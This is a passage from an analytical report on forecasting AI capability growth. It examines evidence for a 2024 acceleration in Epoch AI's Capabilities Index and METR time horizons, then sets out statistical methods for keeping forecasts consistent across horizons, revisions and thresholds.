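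A flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data through June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It chose six months as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and working with a short series.

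It then checked how easily the rankings changed by dropping each observation in turn, or each 10% block of days in the daily versions of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, compared with a single line from 2023 onward. On those three, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

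WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast its scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

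The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The measures also cover many of the same AI models, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for acceleration.

I also discount the forecasting test somewhat. Each window used only earlier scores, but Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Someone forecasting in June 2024 would have had little reason to prepare a separate line for them. The windows also all cover the same bend, so they test the methods on only one shift. The results are good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster using these methods would catch the next shift.

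### How much depends on GPT-4

Epoch AI later refitted the two lines to ECI data from 1 September 2026. The new line rises 14.2 points a year, compared with 6.4 for the old one, and was already 4.7 points higher when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In this report's terms, the jump is a growth shock and the faster growth is a trend shift. The jump accounted for most of the gap between the lines until about April 2025, and the faster growth has accounted for most of it since.

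From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, 18 models set an overall record. A single line fitted to their scores leaves a sum of squared errors of 167, while separate lines before and after the first reasoning models reduce it to 19. The two-line fit is better by 30 points on BIC, where a difference of 10 would normally count as very strong evidence for a shift.

That comparison assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that capability has growth shocks with a standard deviation of 3 points a year. Each growth rate comes from a little under two years of data, so the difference between them, 7.8 points a year, has a standard error of about 3.1 and is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors if the break date was fixed in advance and about 2.95 if it was chosen after seeing the data, so the difference is significant only if the date was fixed in advance. Epoch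 AI had a reason outside the data for its choice of date, the release of a new kind of model, but it picked that reason after the scores had risen.

The estimate also depends heavily on one model. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning line rises at 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and BIC's preference for two lines falls from 30 points to about 4. GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors, so a series that begins with its release begins with a nearly flat year. If GPT-4 was itself a large growth shock, the old growth rate looks too low because the record starts just after the shock. (Two Go-playing systems had a similar influence on the estimated slowdown in training compute around 2018.)

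Epoch AI's April study is less vulnerable to this problem because it added a score for GPT-3.5 from March 2022 and tested the effect of dropping single observations. It also found the acceleration in time horizons and mathematics, so a shift of some size very probably happened. But on the ECI, the new rate could be about 1.3 to 2.2 times the old one, depending on whether GPT-4 belongs in the earlier trend.

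### What caused the 2024 bend

Epoch AI attributes the bend to reasoning models but says the division between these and other models isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power to run models, relying more on reinforcement learning after the initial training, and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's later analysis also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. That leaves no comparison group from then on, so the fitted lines cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

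The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. On this account, the 2024 bend was a speedup at OpenAI, which then led for long enough that its own trend became the frontier trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also reached about twice their earlier rate. People have credited this later bend to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it came from Anthropic making the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

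Epoch AI's data mostly fit this account. OpenAI's best score rose by 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to August 2024 and by 13.6 points in the next four months. Anthropic's best score rose at 12 points a year between February and October 2024 and at 13.5 over the following eleven months, with no visible bend. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 22 points a year.

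However, the size of Anthropic's speedup is uncertain. If the series stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is only 16. Google DeepMind's record is even more erratic. Its best score rose 4 points between November 2025 and August 2026, then about 9 more by October, when Epoch AI gave Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166. Looking at one developer at a time shows who caused a change in the frontier but leaves fewer observations for measuring it.

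The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If each developer speeds up once, when it adopts a new training method, the frontier can accelerate again when a faster developer takes the lead, but growth should then settle at a steady rate. If coding agents are speeding up research, growth should keep accelerating at every developer that uses them heavily. The spacing of the ECI scale could also account for part of the bend.

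### Four curves that fit METR's data equally well

Finding that progress sped up in 2024 doesn't show whether it is still speeding up. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of the results behind METR's time horizons, examines this question with a Bayesian model that estimates AIs' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, much as the ECI does. In the model, a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, which implies exponential growth in time horizons; a quadratic; a power law; or an S-shaped curve that levels off.

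All four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting omitted results differ by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities are almost equally well calibrated. The table gives the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
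| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exact.

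The prediction scores are a weak test of the curves. When a few of an AI's results are left out, its ability can still be estimated from the many that remain, so the prediction hardly depends on the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's method of forecasting later models from earlier ones is a harder test, but with so few releases it could not single out one accelerating curve either.

These findings are compatible with a shift in 2024. The main analysis uses only METR's newer data, which begin around then, and gives a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential. Adding the older models produces a visible bend that no single smooth curve fits well. The reanalysis did not include a line with a break, although one looks like a better fit to METR's full chart.

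The power-law model allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and the data gave some evidence for faster growth and none for slower growth. For a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the data barely changed the date the prior had suggested.

The reanalysis also argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long because they don't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Replies from METR's side dispute this, and a statistician who works with METR used another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement is mainly about the level of the horizons. In the linear model, allowing for the variation in difficulty moves the forecast date for an 80% horizon of 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034, a smaller difference than that between the linear and quadratic curves.

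### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued in February 2026 that growth had already passed its fastest point. Besides the combined model of base and reasoning abilities described earlier, the paper fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, when the time horizon was gaining minutes fastest, was 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

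The comparison favours the S-shaped curve for two reasons unrelated to whether progress will plateau. The curve has an extra parameter, and the paper measured errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the total error. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and that it judged its curves only on the data used to fit them. It presents the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

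An S-shaped curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so its value there gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. METR had put the time horizon of GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, at 138 minutes. If the curve passed near that value, its ceiling was below about 4.6 hours, or below about 7 hours using METR's later revision of GPT-5's score. The month the paper appeared, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the low end of the interval was 5 hours, so this result was not decisive on its own.

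The ECI also provides evidence against the supposed inflection. The best score was 147 on the date of the supposed inflection, 162.5 a year later and 174 in November 2026. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the first year's gain corresponds to about three doublings, which would make horizons about eight times as long. Growth in minutes could not have been slowing during that year.

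The paper's combined model is harder to reject. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. METR's chart had ended by then, so there are no time horizons for comparing the two forecasts. The ECI has risen since June, which is evidence against an early plateau, but only on a different scale. *Position*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML, still claims that the inflection point has passed. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate such forecasts.

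### Updating the growth rate after one surprise

The Kalman filter adds only part of a surprise to the estimated growth rate, so a forecaster can account for the surprise without declaring a trend shift.

Suppose that a forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 14 points over the next year, and it rises by 19. Annual noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error in the forecast growth rate has a standard deviation of 2. The corresponding variances are 9 and 4, so the filter attributes 4/13 of the surprise to the growth rate:

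$$\frac{4}{4+9}\times 5 = 1.5$$

The new estimate is 15.5 points a year. The other 3.5 points of the surprise count as noise.

Now suppose that the growth rate also drifts, adding a variance of 9 to the uncertainty about the rate. (One shift of 8 points every seven years or so, about the size of the 2024 change, would produce that much.) The rate's variance is then 13, and the update doubles:

$$\frac{13}{13+9}\times 5 = 3.0$$

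The difference grows if a second year also comes in 5 points above the revised forecast. The filter without drift then raises the estimated rate by only another 1.2 points, because it treats the rate as fixed and its uncertainty about that rate has shrunk. The filter with drift raises it by another 3.1. In total, the estimated rate has risen by 2.7 points a year without drift and 6.0 with drift.

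### What forecasters could have known at the time

The 2024 bend took time to become visible, though it looks obvious on a chart drawn in 2026. The table shows how the average growth in record scores since OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, would have looked after each later model.

| Date | Newest record | Growth since o1 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9 |
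| June 2025 | o3-pro | 10.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 11.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 12.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 13.4 |

In March 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that reasoning had brought a one-time jump and that progress had returned to its old pace of about 6 points a year. This was partly because o1 scored 1.6 points above the line Epoch AI now draws through the reasoning models, so early estimates of growth since o1 were too low. The trend shift became clear only as more models were released.

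Statisticians distinguish between *filtered* and *smoothed* estimates. A filtered estimate of the growth rate on some date uses only data up to that date. A smoothed estimate also uses later data, so it is more accurate, and it can place the start of a shift at a time when nobody could have detected it. Smoothed estimates are the right ones for explaining the past, but using them to test a forecasting method is a form of cheating, because it gives the method information it would not have had at the time.

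The table still gives its hypothetical forecasters information they would not have had, because it uses scores from September 2026. When Claude Fable 5 set its record in June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. The gap between the two models barely changed, but both scores had risen by the equivalent of about a month and a half of normal progress. A true real-time estimate needs the scores Epoch AI had published at the time, so nobody can reconstruct one properly without an archive of old versions.

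### The record of 174

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI. Based on Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, the forecast for a new record on that date was about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The score was at the very top of that interval.

The change to a Bayesian method in the same month explains little of this. According to Epoch AI, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, and no frontier model's score changed notably. As a rough check, GPT-6 Astra scored above 166 in October and 169 in November, so the new method can't have raised its score by more than about 3 points. Subtracting 1 point from Fable 5.2's score lowers the apparent growth since Claude Fable 5 from 27 to 25 points a year, still far above 14.

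Chance is a better explanation than rescaling. New records have come about seven times a year, and one in twenty should fall above a 90% interval even if the trend hasn't changed, so a result like this one should occur about once every three years. Epoch AI notes that AI contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but also that the score is just one data point.

The filter raises the estimated growth rate moderately. Subtracting 1 point for the new method leaves a surprise of about 5 points. Only five months had passed since the last record in the fitted trend, so a higher growth rate had had little time to raise the score. With the same noise and uncertainty as in the earlier example, plus a measurement error of 2 points, the increase is about 1.0 point a year without drift and 2.8 with it, which puts the new estimate between 15 and 17 points a year. Adding the new score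 to Epoch AI's regression gives 15.6.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached a level similar to Fable 5.2's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the ECI, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. The second result makes it less likely that a lucky measurement explains Fable 5.2's score, unless an error at the top of the scale affects both models. But a growth shock would also produce two strong models close together, so GPT-6.2 Astra is much weaker evidence that the growth *rate* has changed.

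Only later releases can show whether the trend has shifted. If November brought only a growth shock, future records should rise at 14 points a year from the new, higher level. If the rate is now 20 points a year, they should be 6 points higher than that after one year. Annual noise and measurement error would give that one-year comparison a standard deviation of about 4 points, so it would take a little over a year and a half for even a shift of this size to reach two standard deviations.

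## Making forecasts agree across horizons and revisions

When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, forecasters had more than one forecast to update. Raising the estimated growth rate from 14 to 16 points a year adds 2 points to the forecast for next year and 10 points to the forecast for five years ahead. It also raises the chance of reaching 200 by any given date. A forecaster who changes only one of these numbers ends up with inconsistent forecasts.

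Four conditions keep forecasts consistent across horizons and revisions. Forecasts for all horizons should come from one set of possible futures, and they shouldn't depend on whether the model uses monthly or yearly steps. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it tomorrow. Finally, the chance of reaching a threshold should come from the same futures as the forecast of the level.

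### One set of futures for every horizon

The easiest way to meet the first condition is to simulate whole paths. For each path, the forecaster draws today's level and growth rate, then applies growth shocks and drift one year at a time until the last year of the forecast. With 10,000 saved paths, the one-year forecast is the spread of the paths after one year, and the ten-year forecast is the spread of the same paths after ten.

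A simulation can understate long-run uncertainty if it mistakenly redraws today's growth rate every year instead of drawing it once per path. In the compute example, the standard error of that rate is 0.05 OOM a year. With one draw per path, the resulting uncertainty grows to 0.5 OOM after ten years. With yearly draws, it reaches only 0.16 OOM because the errors partly cancel. The one-year forecast is the same in both cases, so checking it won't reveal the mistake.

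Nothing keeps separately fitted forecasts consistent with each other, so together they can imply a path that is possible but that nobody chose to forecast. Suppose one model predicts growth of 0.7 OOM next year and another predicts 4 OOM over ten years. The two forecasts imply average growth of 0.37 OOM a year over the last nine years, a slowdown from 5x a year to 2.3x.

The ranges can conflict too. Suppose a forecaster using the local linear trend model gives a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM one year ahead and 0.20 OOM three years ahead. The model doesn't allow this. Growth shocks and drift in the first year still affect the level in the third, and later years add more of both. Transitory noise doesn't last, but the third observation has noise of its own. (This assumes that errors in today's level and growth rate tend to go in the same direction, as they normally do.)

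For both figures to be right, at least a third of any first-year surprise would have to disappear, on average, by the third year. A known future event could cause that. Suppose a new data centre will increase the largest training run by 0.6 OOM, and it is equally likely to open just before or just after next year's forecast date. That alone gives the one-year forecast a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM. By year three the data centre will be open either way, so its opening date no longer adds uncertainty. If everything else is unusually predictable, the three-year figure could be 0.20 OOM. The forecaster would have to add the data centre to the model.

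Expecting calmer years ahead can justify a smaller expected error for growth in a later year, but not for the level reached by then. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2012) discusses the fall in the volatility of the US economy around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 could well have had a smaller expected error for growth in 1985 than for growth in 1983. But the level of output in 1985 also includes the shocks of 1983 and 1984, so the calmer later years don't make it easier to forecast than the level in 1983.

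A more general rule applies to forecasts for the same target date. A good forecast made in 2028 for the end of 2030 should be at least as accurate, on average, as one made in 2026, because the forecaster can always repeat the old one. This remains true when volatility changes or a known event is approaching.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

An *iterated* forecast applies one model of yearly change repeatedly. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, for example one that relates this year's growth to total growth over the next three years. Iterated forecasts agree across horizons because they come from the same set of paths, but an error in the yearly model can compound. Direct forecasts avoid this compounding but may contradict each other.

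Patton and Timmermann give an example in which both methods go wrong. A series depends weakly on its value one year ago (weight 0.1) and strongly on its value two years ago (weight 0.8). A forecaster who doesn't know this uses only the latest value. The table gives the average squared error as a share of the series' variance.

| Method | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.75 | 0.28 |
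| Iterated | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Both methods forecast more accurately two years ahead than one year ahead, which is a sign that the model is wrong. The forecaster could immediately improve the one-year forecast by reusing the direct two-year forecast made a year earlier. A better solution is to add the missing two-year pattern to the model. Computing growth could follow such a pattern if new chips arrived every second year.

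In this example, the direct method is much more accurate two years ahead. Making forecasts consistent across horizons can therefore reduce accuracy when the yearly model is poor, as it did for the velocity of money in Saligari and Snyder's study.

Long-range AI forecasts, though, have too little data for the direct method. Ten years of compute growth contain one ten-year change and eight three-year changes, at most three of which don't overlap. Even much longer records can give poor results. Chudý and colleagues simulated a direct method that bases its intervals on the spread of past averages over periods as long as the forecast. The intervals became too narrow as the horizon grew. When the effects of shocks faded very slowly, the intervals contained the outcome only about half as often as they should have. Adjustments raised coverage by 20 percentage points, but it could still be too low.

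A reasonable compromise is to choose the model's variances so that its forecasts are most accurate two or three years ahead, then iterate that one model to longer horizons.

### Reconciling separate forecasts

Sometimes a forecaster already has two forecasts and wants to keep the information in both. Forecast reconciliation adjusts them until they add up. Let $S$ be the sum of ten yearly growth forecasts and $D$ a separate forecast of ten-year growth, with error variances $V_S$ and $V_D$. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate is

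$$\frac{V_D\,S + V_S\,D}{V_S + V_D}$$

Suppose the yearly forecasts add up to 7.0 OOM with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a separate forecast of the total is 6.0 OOM with a standard deviation of 0.8. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 6.64 OOM. Both forecasts probably use some of the same data, so their errors are correlated and the formula also needs a covariance term.

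The yearly forecasts now have to fall by 0.36 OOM in total. Each year's share of the cut should be the covariance between its growth and the ten-year total, divided by the variance of the total. Equal cuts would be a mistake if the later years are more uncertain.

The same adjustment works for whole distributions. To weight each simulated path, the forecaster takes the path's ten-year value and divides its probability density under the separate forecast by its density under the simulation. The weighted paths then match the separate forecast at ten years, and the same weights adjust the forecasts for earlier years to be consistent with it.

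In the compute example, lowering the ten-year forecast by 1 OOM in this way lowers the five-year forecast by 0.33 OOM and the one-year forecast by 0.02 OOM. So two people can disagree by a factor of ten about compute a decade from now and still give almost the same forecast for next year.

### Changing the time step

A forecaster may want monthly steps to match AI model releases or to estimate the month in which AI will reach a threshold. Switching from annual to monthly steps shouldn't change the forecast for ten years ahead, so each part of the forecasting model needs its own conversion.

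| Quantity | Yearly value | Monthly value | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth shock | 0.15 OOM | 0.043 OOM | Divide by √12 |
| Drift | 0.08 OOM a year | 0.0019 OOM a month | Divide by 12^1.5 |
| Persistence of the growth rate | 0.80 | 0.98 | Take the twelfth root |
| Chance of a break | 10% | 0.87% | Take the twelfth root of the chance of no break |
| Measurement error | 1.8 ECI points | 1.8 ECI points | None |

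The variances of twelve monthly growth shocks add up to the yearly variance, so the yearly standard deviation is divided by √12 to get the monthly one. Drift needs the same division and then another by 12, because the monthly model measures growth per month instead of per year. Without the second division, the drift term's standard deviation at ten years would be 17 OOM instead of about 1.5. Measurement error stays the same because a test's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's time step.

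Even with the right conversion, the drift variance at ten years is slightly lower with yearly steps (1.82 OOM²) than with monthly steps (2.11 OOM²). The yearly model changes the growth rate only at the end of each year, so a change doesn't affect the level until the following year. In the monthly model, a change in January has already affected the level by December.

The remedy is to let the growth rate drift continuously and work out exactly what happens between two dates. If they are $\Delta$ years apart, the level and growth rate follow

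$$\mu_{t+\Delta} = \mu_t + \Delta\,g_t + \eta, \qquad g_{t+\Delta} = g_t + \zeta$$

where the two random terms have

$$\text{Var}(\eta) = \sigma_\eta^2\Delta + \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma_\zeta^2\Delta^3, \qquad \text{Var}(\zeta) = \sigma_\zeta^2\Delta, \qquad \text{Cov}(\eta,\zeta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\zeta^2\Delta^2$$

The extra terms come from changes in the growth rate between the two dates. A change at time $s$ has $\Delta - s$ years left to affect the level. The squares of these remaining times sum to $\Delta^3/3$, and the times themselves sum to $\Delta^2/2$.

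With these formulas, yearly, monthly and daily steps all give a ten-year drift variance of $0.08^2 \times 10^3/3$, or 2.13 OOM². This is 0.31 more than the ordinary yearly model gives, and 0.29 of the difference comes from the covariance. If the growth rate rises during a year, that year's level is probably higher than expected too, but the ordinary model treats the two as independent.

This correction increases the ten-year standard deviation in the compute example from 1.52 to 1.61 OOM. The increase is far smaller than the uncertainty about the drift variance, but including the correction takes no extra effort.

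Continuous time also suits AI capability data because strong models come out at irregular intervals, some twelve days apart and others about eleven months apart. If growth shocks on the ECI have a standard deviation of 3 points over a year, it is about 0.5 points over twelve days and 2.9 points over eleven months. *Maximum approximate likelihood estimation of general continuous-time state-space models* (2020) describes a common shortcut of treating irregular observations as evenly spaced, which here would mean treating twelve days of progress like eleven months of it.

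Ecologists have a similar problem when they track animals. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) models an animal's changing velocity and adds it up over the time between two sightings, however long, to get its change in location. Velocity corresponds to the growth rate, and location to the level.

Software may still use an approximation. *VISTA-SSM* (2024), a method for irregularly sampled series, keeps only the terms proportional to $\Delta$. In the local linear trend model, this drops the covariance and the $\Delta^3$ term. When $\Delta$ is one year, the result is the ordinary yearly model. The approximation causes little error over a few weeks, but a forecaster shouldn't use it to cover several years in a single step.

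### Revisions should be unpredictable

The third condition is that the expected revision to a forecast for a given date should be zero. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by 7 OOM by the end of 2036, but also expects next year's estimate for that date to be about 7.5 OOM. The forecaster already has any reason to expect the higher number, so the forecast should be about 7.5 OOM now. New information may still move it in either direction.

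*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tests whether forecasters use all the information in their own past forecasts. If they do, neither their revisions nor their final errors should correlate with earlier revisions. In tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, 50 of 51 showed a positive correlation between revisions. Upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, so forecasters were adjusting too slowly.

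Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found the same slow response in about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982. They suggested that forecasters disliked looking inconsistent and so avoided large, sudden changes.

The test is a simple regression:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = a_0 + a_1(\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}) + \text{error}$$

Revisions are too small if $a_1$ is positive and too large if it is negative. Suppose compute grows by 0.3 OOM more than expected in a year. With the growth shocks and drift used earlier, the Kalman filter adds 41% of the surprise to the estimated growth rate. The forecast for a date now nine years away should then rise by 1.41 OOM, including the 0.3 that has already happened. A cautious forecaster who adds only 20% raises it by 0.84 OOM and leaves a predictable error of 0.57 OOM.

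Forecasters don't always adjust slowly. *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) applied this regression to forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff. The few significant coefficients were all negative, so in those cases the staff had overreacted.

All of these tests need repeated forecasts of the same date. A forecast for 2027 made in 2026 and one for 2028 made in 2027 are both one-year forecasts, but the second doesn't revise the first. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, used about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven target dates. AI forecasters rarely have that many. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows that pooling several target dates can make the test more powerful when each has only a few forecasts. The benefit will be smaller for AI if one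 surprising model release changes the forecasts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 at once.

Patton and Timmermann's test checks all the revisions at once by regressing the outcome on the earliest forecast and every later revision. If the forecasts are optimal, the intercept is zero and every coefficient is one. A coefficient of 1.5 on the 2027 revision would mean that the forecasters should have revised their forecast by 50% more that year.

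The errors of good forecasts should not shrink as the horizon grows, and the variance of a revision should be no more than twice its covariance with the outcome. Random changes of mind can break the second limit because they increase the variance of the revisions without making them better predictors. In simulations with 100 observations and equally noisy forecasts at every horizon, the check on error size had little power, while the check on revisions caught the problem about 70 to 99% of the time.

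Some versions of the tests replace the outcome with the last forecast before the target date. This helps when the outcome is hard to measure or changes after publication, as ECI scores do.

Patton and Timmermann tested the Federal Reserve forecasts over 79 quarters and rejected the hypothesis that they were optimal for output growth and two measures of inflation. For one inflation measure, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, even though forecasters have less information at those horizons and should stay closer to the average.

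### How far a forecast should move

Unpredictable revisions can still be too large or too small. If new information moves a forecast a long way, it should usually also leave the forecaster more certain. For the expected value of a quantity on a fixed date,

$$\text{variance today} = \text{expected squared revision} + \text{expected variance after the revision}$$

In the compute forecast with drift of 0.08 and a growth rate estimated by the Kalman filter, the standard deviation for a date ten years away is 1.90 OOM. A year later, it will be 1.67 OOM for the same date. The variance falls from 3.61 to 2.77, so the standard deviation of the revision is the square root of 0.84, or 0.92 OOM. A forecaster who believes this model should expect to change the ten-year estimate by roughly a factor of eight within a year.

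A quick way to check a published forecast is to compare its interval with the size of its revisions. If the interval includes only growth shocks, the ten-year standard deviation is 0.47 OOM and a typical first-year revision is 0.15 OOM. A forecaster who publishes that interval but regularly revises the central estimate by 0.9 OOM is acting as if the growth rate can change, so the interval should include that uncertainty.

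*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops a test from this principle. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the forecaster's probability, and movement is the sum of squared changes in $p$. If the forecaster updates rationally, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

The chance that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 0.1875.

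Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, price movement matched the fall in uncertainty almost exactly, once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The test is weak when applied to one forecaster and one question, so it takes many questions to show that somebody changes their mind too much. A series of forecasts that starts at 50% and ends in certainty has an expected movement of 0.25, but the proven threshold for rejecting it with 95% confidence is about 2.07.

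Simulation noise can also make a sound forecaster fail. With 100 paths, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Each rerun with new random numbers adds about 0.005 to the movement, even if nothing has happened. After 50 updates that comes to 0.25, as much as the total expected movement. Forecasters can avoid this by using far more paths or by reusing the same random numbers for each update.

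For quantities such as compute, forecasters cannot apply the test to central estimates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely under some process. A series of forecasts that jumps by two orders of magnitude a year looks reasonable only if its intervals are very wide, so forecasters should publish a variance with each estimate.

These rules apply to means and probabilities but not to medians. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will pass some test in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will take until 2046, and the forecaster will learn which next year. The median is 2028 today. Next year it will be either 2028 or 2046, with an average of about 2035, so even a forecaster who has made no mistake should expect the median to move later on average. Repeated revisions in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of bias in a median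 arrival date than in a probability.

### Reaching a threshold

Suppose a forecaster's median for compute growth over ten years is 7 OOM, but the same forecaster gives a 30% chance of reaching 7 OOM within ten years. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a median of 7 OOM implies at least a 50% chance of reaching that level by year ten.

It may be higher than 50%, because a path can cross a threshold and then fall back. The chance of *first crossing* a threshold by some date is therefore at least as high as the chance of being above it on that date. For a threshold $a$ above today's level, a known growth rate $g$ and growth shocks with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of crossing within $T$ years is

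$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{gT-a}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right) + e^{2ga/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-a-gT}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at time $T$, and the second covers paths that crossed earlier and fell back.

With growth of 0.7 OOM a year and shocks of 0.15 OOM, the chance of being 3 OOM above today's level in four years is 25%, and the chance of having crossed that threshold at some point is 27%. The two are close because fast growth leaves little time for falling back. If the growth rate were zero, the chance of having crossed the threshold would be exactly double the chance of being above it at the end. The distinction therefore matters more for prices or spending than for fast-growing compute. For a record, such as the largest training run so far, the two probabilities are the same because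 a record can't fall.

Measurement error can make a much bigger difference. Suppose five models have a true ability of 167 on the ECI, and each score has an independent error of 1.8 points. Each model has about a 5% chance of scoring 170 or more, but the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The simulation should record both the best measured score, which is used to forecast when a safety policy triggered by the first score of 170 will take effect, and the true ability, which is used to forecast what AI can really do.

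When the growth rate drifts, the crossing formula no longer applies, but the forecaster can record the date when each saved path first crosses the threshold. Monthly steps are better than yearly ones for this, because a program that checks only at the end of each year will report arrival dates about half a year late on average.

Dates derived from a forecast of the level are usually skewed, even when the level forecast isn't. In the compute example with continuous drift, median growth after five years is 3.5 OOM, with an 80% interval of 0.85 OOM either side. The median time to reach 3.5 OOM is five years, but the 80% interval runs from about 4.0 to 6.8 years. Slow growth leaves more time for the growth rate to change, which stretches the late side of the interval. A symmetric interval around the median date would therefore contradict the level forecast.

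### Medians, means and compounding

Adding up one-year medians gives the right ten-year median only in special cases, such as when all the uncertainty is normally distributed on a log scale. Suppose compute has an 80% chance each year of growing by 0.7 OOM and a 20% chance of growing by 1.2 OOM. The median for each year is 0.7 OOM, so the medians add up to 7 OOM over ten years. But the median number of high-growth years in ten is two, so median growth over the decade is 8 OOM, which is ten times more growth than the sum of the medians implies.

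The mean log growth over several years is the sum of the yearly means, whatever the shape of the distribution and whether or not the years are independent. Here the mean is 0.8 OOM a year, or 8 OOM over ten years.

The mean growth *factor* can be much higher than the median because a few very fast futures can dominate it. If log growth is normal with variance $V$ in OOM², the mean factor is the median factor times $10^{1.15V}$. In the compute example with yearly steps, the mean is only 7% above the median after one year, but after ten years the median is 10 million and the mean is about 4.4 billion. Multiplying ten one-year means gives about 19 million, because it assumes the years are independent and so misses the futures in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

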